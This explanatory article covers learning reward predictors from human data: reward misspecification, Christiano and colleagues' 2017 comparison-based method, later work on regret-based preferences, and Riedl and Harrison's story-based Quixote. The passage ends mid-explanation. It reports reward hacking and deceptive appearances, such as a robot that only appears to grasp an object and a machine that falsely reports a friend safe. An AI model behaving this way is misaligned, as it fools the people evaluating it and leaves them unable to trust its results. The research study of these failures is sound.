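# Learning Reward Predictors for Complex Human Values: The First Experiments and the Problem of Finding the Right Data

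## What is a learned reward predictor, and why learn one?

A reward predictor is a model that learns from human data to estimate, as a number, how good an agent's behaviour is. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Games suit this method because the score can serve as the reward. Answering emails, running a business and tidying a kitchen have no score, so people have to convey what counts as doing well in another way. They can provide evidence such as judgements or examples, which the reward predictor uses to learn what reward to give the agent.

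### Clearing a table

Picture a robot with one arm and a camera, in front of a table with six dirty dishes on it. At every step the robot is in some situation (researchers say "state"): what the camera shows, where the arm is. It then takes an action, such as a movement of the gripper. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and a policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. In the standard formulation, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, set out, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards over time:

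r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. The robot tries different actions, and the learning algorithm makes the ones that led to more reward more likely, so nobody has to program the movements.

So the reward function has to describe the whole task. An engineer might subtract one point per step for every dish that the camera still detects on the table. If carrying a dish to the sink takes one step, a robot that carries all six receives −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, which totals −15 with γ set to 1. A robot that sweeps all the dishes onto the floor in the first step, or throws a tablecloth over them, receives 0. Both shortcuts score higher than the behaviour the engineer intended, and a good learning algorithm is likely to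 find one of them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also uses the example of cleaning a table to introduce the difficulty of specifying a reward. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function that roughly captures the intention will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people wanted.

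Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues that patches such as a penalty for broken dishes generally fail, because the system still maximises the same flawed quantity and takes the nearest route that isn't forbidden. This penalty would rule out the sweep but not the tablecloth. Soares takes his explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, optimisation will often push the others to extreme values. The engineer's formula doesn't include where the dishes end up, so the system could leave them anywhere.

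Soares doubts that the engineer could list every bad route beforehand, and cites as evidence a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm found a solution that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The experimenters had not thought of radio reception as part of the problem.

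### A separate part that supplies the reward

A reward predictor is a model that learns from human data how to assign rewards, replacing a formula written by an engineer. Christiano and colleagues write it as r̂(o, a), a function that takes an observation and an action and returns a number. The hat marks it as an estimate. Once the predictor is in place, the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any suitable algorithm can be used.

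Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it. They call the predictor a "reward model", as most later papers do. Because the two parts are separate, an engineer can switch to a stronger learning algorithm and keep the rest of the set-up. When the robot misbehaves, the engineer can also check whether the predictor gave the tablecloth a high number or whether the predictor was right and the policy performed poorly. Those two faults are hard to tell apart in a system that learns actions directly from people.

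The more direct alternative to learning a reward is to copy demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, a person does the task and a model learns to take the same actions in the same situations, without using a reward. This works only if somebody can do the task, and Christiano and colleagues point to robots with many joints and very unhuman bodies, which people can hardly steer. But people can often judge tasks they cannot do well themselves, and Zhang and colleagues report a 2018 experiment in which an agent that learned from its trainers' feedback outperformed them at the task. Leike and colleagues base their programme partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They admit exceptions, such as a bare yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to check as to give, though they think checking becomes easier again when the answer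 comes with an explanation.

Why not let a person watch the robot and use the person's scores directly as rewards? Mainly because of the cost. Modern reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and one score per second for 1,000 hours comes to 3.6 million scores. Christiano and colleagues put the necessary saving at several orders of magnitude. A predictor achieves it by learning from feedback on a small sample and estimating the rest. In exchange, the agent now optimises an estimate, which may be wrong in just those situations that nobody judged. (Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter later built a formal model of agents with such predictors.)

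### What makes values complex

A patient engineer might still be able to write a reward function by hand for the dishes example. The case for learning one is stronger for complex human values, meaning things people care about that depend on context, have many parts and are hard to write as a short formula.

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent machine that acts to produce as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares describes the possible results by how many human-shaped things appear happy, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. In all ordinary experience, the things that look happy are people, who are about two metres tall and do matter morally. But Hibbard's goal depends only on the number of things that appear happy, and the machine can make that number highest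 by producing very many small, easily made animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser but have no moral worth. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

The example rests on a thesis Soares takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, that human values are complex and fragile. Complex means that no simple starting point generates all their parts. They are fragile because a failure in one part, such as too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all of the value. Soares does not defend the thesis in the paper, but a reader can reject fragility and keep most of the argument, because complexity alone makes hand-written rewards unattractive.

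Soares observes that nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in video either, yet a trainable system can learn to recognise them. Values might be learned the same way, but the training data can omit the same things a written formula would. Suppose the data contain real happy people, rated high, and real suffering people, rated low. The simplest pattern that fits may again be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good, because nobody thought to include a smiling puppet with a low rating. Soares wants a learner that can notice which dimensions its data leave open and ask about them. He warns that such a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns, and ask whether the happy figures need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

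Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, identifies an earlier problem in how researchers define value. Economics and decision theory use preference, which is in effect a function from the state of a person and of the world to a choice. The function gives the option the person takes, but not the reason. One of Sotala's examples is a psychological test for small children. A child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the tray that she did *not* point at. Three-year-olds understand the rule and still often point at the tray with five. An observer who infers values from choices alone has to conclude that these children prefer fewer treats.

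New situations raise a different difficulty. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A list of earlier rulings without their reasons could not have supported that judgement. Sotala adds that preferences alone do not distinguish wanting something from liking it, or explain how values change.

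He is more tentative about his own replacement theory, which is that values are concepts to which people have come to attach good or bad feelings because of past rewards. He concedes that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. His criticism is more useful, though it does not show that choices are worthless as data. The child who points at the wrong tray also reaches for the bigger bowl at dinner, and a model trained on enough of both kinds of choice might infer what she wants. So the range of situations in the data matters at least as much as their number.

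Leike and colleagues are more hopeful. They assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, on the grounds that most humans can learn each other's intentions and that machine learning has mastered other fuzzy concepts. They also give a short proof that a correct reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves acceptably. If H is not empty, take the reward function that gives a reward every few steps exactly when the history so far belongs to H. Every policy that is optimal for this function behaves acceptably. The proof is sound, but anyone who could write down H would not need a predictor, and the proof does not show that a model could learn this function from a feasible amount of human data.

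### Earlier attempts

Like cloning, inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, but it uses them to work out a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Two need the demonstrator's complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones, and they tested the method on simple problems.

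An ambiguous reward may do no harm as long as the task stays the same. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. This is less reassuring for human values, because we want the learned reward to be right even in situations that no expert has demonstrated. Soares raises a further objection to methods that define preferences over observations alone. Suppose a machine's operator has a friend who must go into hiding. One machine takes the friend to safety. Another abandons the friend, reports that all is well, and uses the resources it saved to make the operator's life pleasant. If the operator believes the report, she observes a better outcome with the second machine, although hardly anyone who knew the facts would prefer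 it. Preferences defined only over observations cannot capture the fact that people care whether the friend is actually safe.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested TAMER, a framework for training agents from human approval, on two small tasks. People watched an agent on a screen and pressed one key for good and another for bad. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents for Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has the momentum to climb out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The Tetris agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by their third game. The best automatic method in the comparison eventually cleared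 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games to get there and had learned nothing in the first 500.

TAMER learns a model of human judgement, but uses it differently from the reward predictors above. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval and does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects. This makes learning fast, but it requires a trainer who knows which moves are good, whereas a reward predictor in the sense of Leike and colleagues requires only someone who can recognise a good outcome. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same move earns less praise later.

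Comparisons require less of a person, who only has to indicate which of two behaviours is better. Akrour and colleagues developed this approach between 2011 and 2014, in *APRIL* (2012) and other papers. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2012 and 2014 papers compared whole trajectories, in small discrete problems and in continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features the researchers coded by hand. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead used pairs of short runs that began in the same state, and tested their method on four benchmark problems. A simulated expert made the comparisons, so the experiments could not show how well the method works with real people.

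These systems learned little that their designers could not have specified in other ways. Knox and Stone told their trainers which score to aim for, and hand-coded features limit in advance what a reward can depend on. Christiano and colleagues would later use human comparisons to learn rewards for video games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. By then, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison had already proposed stories as a source of rewards. Both efforts bear on which human data could teach a reward predictor more than a simple task, a question that earlier work had hardly addressed.

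## How did Christiano and colleagues learn rewards from comparisons?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, an approach later called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano was interested in the deeper difficulties of learning from such evaluations, but few others were while the basic version looked too expensive. The 2017 paper is therefore largely about limiting how much human feedback training needs. Its Atari agents played for 50 million time steps, and people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which total 275,000 steps, or about half a per cent of an agent's play.

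### Three processes that run at once

Christiano and colleagues train two neural networks, a policy and a reward predictor, using three processes that run asynchronously. In the first, the policy acts in a game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of predicted rewards. The second process takes clips of one to two seconds from this behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person, who can choose either clip, call them equally good, or answer "can't tell". The third refits the predictor to the comparisons collected so far and passes the new version to the first.

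The predictor keeps changing during training, so the rewards the policy learns from change too. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which handle changing rewards comparatively well. They kept the standard settings except for a bonus for varied actions, which they adjusted in the robotics tasks because a policy that keeps repeating the same actions won't try others that now earn more.

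The predictor starts untrained, so the first clips came from a policy with random settings. These clips supplied 500 comparisons in the Atari games and a quarter of all comparisons in the robotics tasks. In Atari, the predictor was also trained for 200 rounds before the policy began to learn. Otherwise, the policy might have learned bad behavior from an untrained predictor and never unlearned it.

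### From a choice to a number

Nobody in this set-up ever states a reward. To work back from choices to rewards, Christiano and colleagues need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. They assume that a person tends to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and does so more reliably when the gap is larger:

P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) / [exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) + exp(Σ r̂(o²ₜ, a²ₜ))]

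The left side is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ², and each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The equation follows the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The related Elo system in chess uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

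Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 for a clip in which a robot begins a backflip, and to 1 for a clip in which it lies on its side. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 101 would give the same probability.

People also sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

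Training then adjusts the predictor so that the answers people actually gave become as probable as possible. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ(1) log P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) log P̂(σ² ≻ σ¹)]

The pair μ records the answer: 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if she chose the second, and ½ and ½ for a tie. With natural logarithms, the example gives these losses:

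| Person's answer | Loss, plain formula | Loss, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Second clip is better | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Equally good | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Can't tell | no loss; the pair is left out | no loss; the pair is left out |

If she chooses the first clip, the predictor was nearly right and changes little. If she chooses the second, the loss is large and training moves the two totals closer together. If similar answers follow, the second total eventually overtakes the first. A tie also moves the totals together, because the loss for a tie is lowest (0.69) when they are equal. The allowance for random answers matters most when the totals are far apart. With a gap of 10, an answer against the prediction gives a loss of 10 under the plain formula but never more than 3.0 with the allowance, so a single mistaken answer cannot change the predictor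 much.

The person judges whole clips, but the predictor has to assign a reward to each step. It can learn to do this because similar moments appear in many clips. If the person keeps rejecting clips in which an enemy hits the player's ship in favor of otherwise similar clips, the best way to reduce the training loss is to assign a low reward to the moment of the hit.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two 25-step clips by 125 each, so no predicted choice changes. Christiano and colleagues treat the scale as arbitrary too. They shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescale them to a fixed standard deviation (1 for the robots, 0.05 for Atari), which gives the learning algorithm rewards of a size that suits its settings.

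An arbitrary zero point can still make an agent behave badly. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward means each step earns a point, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish the two reward functions. The problem disappears if every episode has the same length, because the agent then gets the same number of extra points whatever it does.

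Christiano and colleagues gave all episodes a fixed length. Their stated reason is that ending an episode whenever the robot falls over would give the agent information about the task. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about through the comparisons, and they blacked out the score display in the Atari games for the same reason. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing zero point also helps explain why fixed episodes are so common in this field. In their own grid worlds, where episodes could end early, learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically until they added a workaround.

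### Which clips to show

With only a few hundred or a few thousand answers available, it makes sense to ask about pairs whose answer is uncertain. A single network's uncertainty is hard to measure, so Christiano and colleagues train three predictors. Each learns from its own random resample of the comparisons, with 1/e of the data (about 37%) held back to check for overfitting. The policy's reward is the average of the three predictors' outputs, each normalised separately first.

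To choose questions, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three predictors disagree most. A pair is a good candidate if their estimates of the chance that a person prefers the first clip are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but not if all three are 0.8. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They would have preferred to choose each question by the expected value of the information in its answer. Disagreement is a poor measure of that value when the predictors disagree about something that doesn't affect what the agent does next.

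Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this happening in PEBBLE, a later method that draws its questions from a store of past experience. In their simplest test, an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. Most of the segments chosen by disagreement lay outside the region the current policy visited, so the answers improved the predictor in places the agent no longer went. The agent learned much faster when they asked only about recent behaviour. In simulated walking and running tasks, performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store rather than from recent behaviour.

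This can only partly explain the 2017 results. According to the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues already drew candidate pairs from the agent's latest behaviour, and choosing by disagreement still hurt performance in some tasks. Predictors may also disagree most about confusing clips, which are the hardest for a person to judge, but that would not explain the ablation, where a program with access to the true reward gave the answers.

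### Robots and games

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. Agents trained on comparisons had no access to it, but the researchers could use it to grade the results. They compared training on human comparisons, on synthetic comparisons from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward. The human judges were mostly contractors who had read a short description of the task. They took three to five seconds per pair on average, and each experiment used 30 minutes to five hours of their time.

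The eight robotics tasks ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They included a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant", a swimmer, and a pendulum that had to stay upright. The original reward functions included a penalty for large torques, the turning forces in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torques aren't visible in a video.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, although progress was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better. This was apparently because the contractors were told to prefer a robot that stood upright. The task's own reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but that hand-written bonus helped less.

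Surprisingly, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents that learned from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better shaped, meaning that it gives earlier credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. The conference version adds that differences in the scale of the rewards or in the bonus for varied actions may have contributed. One reviewer was not satisfied, since comparisons derived from the true reward should contain less information than the reward itself. Another suspected that people judge clips by their longer-term promise as well as by the reward in them. That may well be true, but it cannot explain this result, because a program made these comparisons from the reward alone.

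The Atari games were harder. Human judges made 5,500 comparisons for each of the seven games, and the results were uneven:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels eventually came near that level, but learned more slowly.
- On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never reached it, though they improved a great deal and often passed the first level of SpaceInvaders.

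On most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because contractors made mistakes, labeled inconsistently with one another, or worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the game.

Qbert was the clear failure. The player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, and the agent trained on human labels did not learn to beat even the first level. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of the game may be too confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the same kind of learning algorithm with access to the score, and did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm. An agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another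 car, so it learns little from the game's own reward. The judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent learn to do it.

Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, while the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so small differences between the results from human and synthetic labels are weak evidence that either works better. The explanations for the Enduro and Qbert results are plausible, but they also rest on one run each. In two robotics tasks, one of the researchers did the judging because time was short.

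In the last experiments, the researchers taught behaviours for which no benchmark reward existed, and judged the comparisons themselves. After 900 comparisons, the hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, learned to run on one leg after 800. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. It managed this for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it.

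The evidence for these three is a set of videos, since the tasks have no score. According to the paper, it is unclear how to write a reward function for them by hand, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, includes one for the backflip. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height and a few other measurements. It took two hours to write and produced a backflip, though a much less elegant one than the agent learned from comparisons. The comparisons took under an hour of human time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

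Two of the reviewers saw little new in the algorithm, and one called it a trivial extension of earlier methods. The paper claims an advance in scale. Its experiments collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the work of Akrour and colleagues but needed less than ten times as much human time, because people watched short clips instead of whole trajectories. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Because these costs are so close, reducing the number of labels further would save little.

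### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. These used synthetic comparisons, 700 per robotics task and generally 5,500 per game.

When the researchers replaced the clips with single frames, which they did only in the robotics tasks, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. The predictor learned more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their effort working out what was going on, so cutting a clip below a second or two saved them hardly any time. The researchers therefore chose clip length based on judging time, looking for the shortest length beyond which that time grew in step with the length of the clip.

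Another test replaced comparisons with scores, training the predictor to output the true total reward of each clip. In the robotics tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to fit. In Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of data was consistently better. The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. This test could not measure that advantage, because a program generated the scores and they were always consistent.

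One test collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but never to win them, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the change in what the agent encounters as it learns. The predictor had seen only early behaviour and had captured only part of the true reward, which the policy then maximised. A beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably gave the predictor many examples of losing points and very few of scoring them.

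Labels gathered during training can correct this. Once the agent starts to rally endlessly, the judge can compare clips of rallies with clips in which it wins a point, and her answers give the predictor the information it lacked. Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback has to be collected as the agent learns. They asked for comparisons less often as training went on. In the robotics tasks, the labelling rate fell to half its initial value after two million time steps and to a third after four million. In Atari, the predictor trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old clips of clumsy play would not outweigh the new ones.

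New labels help only if the judge can see what is wrong. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

### What were the judges judging?

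The formula assumes that people compare the total rewards of two clips. In 2022 Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. For example, in a maze where each step gives a reward of −1, one clip might show an agent taking two steps towards the exit, and another might show it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. Most viewers would surely choose the first, which has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

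To test this on people, they taught participants the rules of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, where a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The average loss, measured as in the table above, was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. People seem to take into account where a clip is heading, but neither model predicts their choices closely, and the evidence comes from one small game.

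In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why the 2017 method still worked so well. If people judge by regret and a researcher fits the summed-reward formula to their choices, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. This is the value of an action minus the value of the best action in the same situation, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still learns the right policy, and learns it more easily because each reward immediately shows whether the last action was a good one. Errors in the approximation can prevent this, particularly where the agent can keep returning to the same situation and collect a positive total each time.

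The mistake matters more for a predictor that people want to use elsewhere. An advantage depends on what would happen next, and so on how the environment works. In Enduro, moving up behind another car is good because overtaking usually follows. If the rules changed so that moving up usually led to a crash, the advantage would change even though the player's goal had not. A network that has learned advantages may therefore have learned which moves are good in one game rather than what the judge wants. Researchers have not examined this much. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, lists robustness to environments with different dynamics among the properties it did not explore. It did find that existing methods often perform poorly when the teacher gives wrong labels.

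People's judgements also depend on what they are told. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to make participants follow a chosen preference model. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret brought their choices closer to the corresponding model, even though nobody told them to use the figure. This is only a proof of concept, since it requires knowing the true reward. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked in the game where they had practised. In a new game, the effect persisted for summed reward but not for regret, possibly because of fatigue, the researchers suspect. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

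Christiano and colleagues had made a similar intervention without presenting it as one. They told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to consider only events they saw, and in the Atari games to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This wording steers people towards judging clips by summed reward, so the formula may have fitted the contractors better than it fitted the 2022 participants. The wording did not steer them completely, since the judges in Enduro still gave credit for closing in on a car that the agent had not yet passed.

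### From backflips to complex values

Christiano and colleagues end the paper by hoping that, in the long run, powerful learning systems will serve complex human values instead of simple goals. The goals they gave contractors were much simpler. For the hopper, contractors were told to judge clips first by the rightward movement of the robot's centre, and to break near-ties by how high the centre was. A programmer could code that rule in a few minutes, and the benchmark already contained a similar one. In most of the experiments, people passed on a rule that somebody had already written down. This was a sensible way to test whether comparisons can convey a goal, but it could not show whether they can convey one that nobody is able to write down. The backflip comes closer to such a goal, since even its hand-written formula did not capture the elegance that the judges rewarded, but viewers can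 still recognise a backflip within a second and a half.

Much of the method does not depend on short clips. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to any two things that a person can rank, and developers of language models later used it for pairs of written answers. The predictor can still be trained separately from the agent, and people still need to label behaviour while the agent trains. That need is probably greater for complex values, because an agent with more options can move further from the behaviour that people originally judged.

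Comparisons would take much longer for complex human values. Five seconds are enough to see whether a ship has been hit, but not to decide whether a business plan is honest. If each careful judgement took an hour, 5,500 comparisons would take nearly three years of full-time work. The Atari predictor also based each reward on only the last four observations, and adding up such rewards cannot show whether an agent has kept a promise it made an hour ago. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention a possible remedy, a network that takes in the whole history, but they did not need it for these tasks.

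The judges also saw everything that mattered, partly because the researchers had removed what the judges could not see, such as the torques. In Soares's example of the friend in hiding, the operator cares about exactly what she cannot see, so nobody could remove it.

Finally, the researchers could check their predictors against a score. Pong counts points, so they knew that their agents had failed at it, and they could measure how much performance they lost by collecting comparisons only at the start of training. There is no such score for honesty or kindness. The researchers would have to judge the result by watching it, as they did with the backflip, and they would know no more about what matters than the people who supplied the comparisons.

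## How did Riedl and Harrison turn stories into rewards?

In February 2016, more than a year before Christiano and colleagues published their experiments, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented another way to get rewards from people. People write down how an errand or an event usually goes, and a program called Quixote turns their stories into rewards, so nobody has to watch the agent and judge it. The program is named after Don Quixote, who reads tales about knights and starts to act like one.

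### Why stories?

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Riedl and Harrison argue that an agent aligned with human values should never harm people, on purpose or by accident. Programmers can't list all the behaviour this rules out, so the agent has to learn values. Stories contain values that a culture holds without spelling them out, and they hypothesise that an AI able to understand stories could learn those values from them.

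Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a prescription as fast as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy and run, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line. A reward for speed favours the robbery, and adding a penalty for theft would still allow queue-jumping. But someone describing an ordinary trip to the pharmacy will probably include queuing and paying without having to think about it.

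Flood (2016), in *Robots could learn human values by reading stories, research suggests*, quotes Riedl and Harrison's list of what stories contain: shared knowledge, social protocols, examples of good and bad behaviour, and ways of coping with adversity. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, adds that stories are also practical, because people need no training to tell them and they can state what a character is thinking, which an observer normally can't see.

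Riedl also describes a serious obstacle, which is that people leave out what their listeners already know. A newspaper report of a bank robbery contains only what made that robbery different from others, so a program that processes a thousand such reports may never detect what happens in all robberies. In a sense, Riedl writes, every story interesting enough to tell is an outlier. A human reader can often infer the norm from the exception, but a program that looks for common patterns can't find events that the stories omit. The solution was to ask people for stories too ordinary to tell unprompted.

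### Sixty bank robberies

Harrison and Riedl (2016) give the fullest account of Quixote in *Learning From Stories*, where they use it to simulate a bank robbery. They point out that a storyteller, unlike someone demonstrating a task, doesn't have to know the agent's environment. As a result, a story may include things the agent cannot do and leave out things it must do.

Their stories came from earlier work in Riedl's group on Scheherazade, a program that writes stories. Older story generators relied on a handwritten model of characters, places and possible actions. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2013) instead learned the model from crowdsourced examples. In a large evaluation, the program's stories about a new topic were comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people.

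Li and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to describe how they thought a bank robbery would take place. The workers had to use simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns, and to call the robber John and the teller Sally. They wrote 60 stories. In a typical one, John walks up to Sally, shows his gun and demands the money. Sally hands it over and calls the police after he leaves, and the story ends with his conviction.

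Sixty people will describe the same moment in different words, forget steps and make mistakes, so Quixote first cleans the stories with the method of Li and colleagues. The program groups sentences with similar meanings and treats each group as an event. For example, "John showed Sally his gun" and "John pulled a gun on Sally" should go in the same group. The program discards any sentence that fits no group.

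It then works out how the events fit together, and stores the result in a plot graph. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, define the graph as

G = ⟨E, P, M⟩

where E is the set of events, P contains the pairs in which one event has to come before the other, and M contains the pairs that never occur in the same story. Some graphs also mark events as optional. The program goes through the events two at a time and uses the stories to decide whether a pair belongs in P or M. In the robbery, Sally has to get the money before she can give it to John, though other events may come in between.

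A plot is any sequence of events that the graph allows. The 60 robbery stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differ from others only in the order of events. Just six events that can happen in any order allow 720 versions. People wrote hardly any of these plots, but Harrison and Riedl treat them all as acceptable. They say this distinguishes their method from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains the examples. Quixote's agent has to stay within the space of plots that the examples define, but it doesn't have to reproduce the examples themselves.

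### From plots to points

The agent cannot perform a sentence, so Quixote has to link events to the actions available in the simulation, each of which has a short label in English. It uses word2vec, a method that represents every word as a list of numbers (a vector) such that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vector of a sentence is the sum of its word vectors. The similarity between an event E and an action label A is then

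sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A)

where the sum runs over the n sentences e in the event, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If an event contains three sentences whose cosines with a label are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the similarity is 0.90. An action corresponds to an event if the similarity is above a threshold that the researchers choose. Quixote deletes events without a corresponding action from every plot.

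The remaining plots go into a trajectory tree, in which every path from the root to a leaf is one plot. The program adds plots one at a time. It follows the existing branches as long as the events agree and starts a new branch where they differ. Take two plots:

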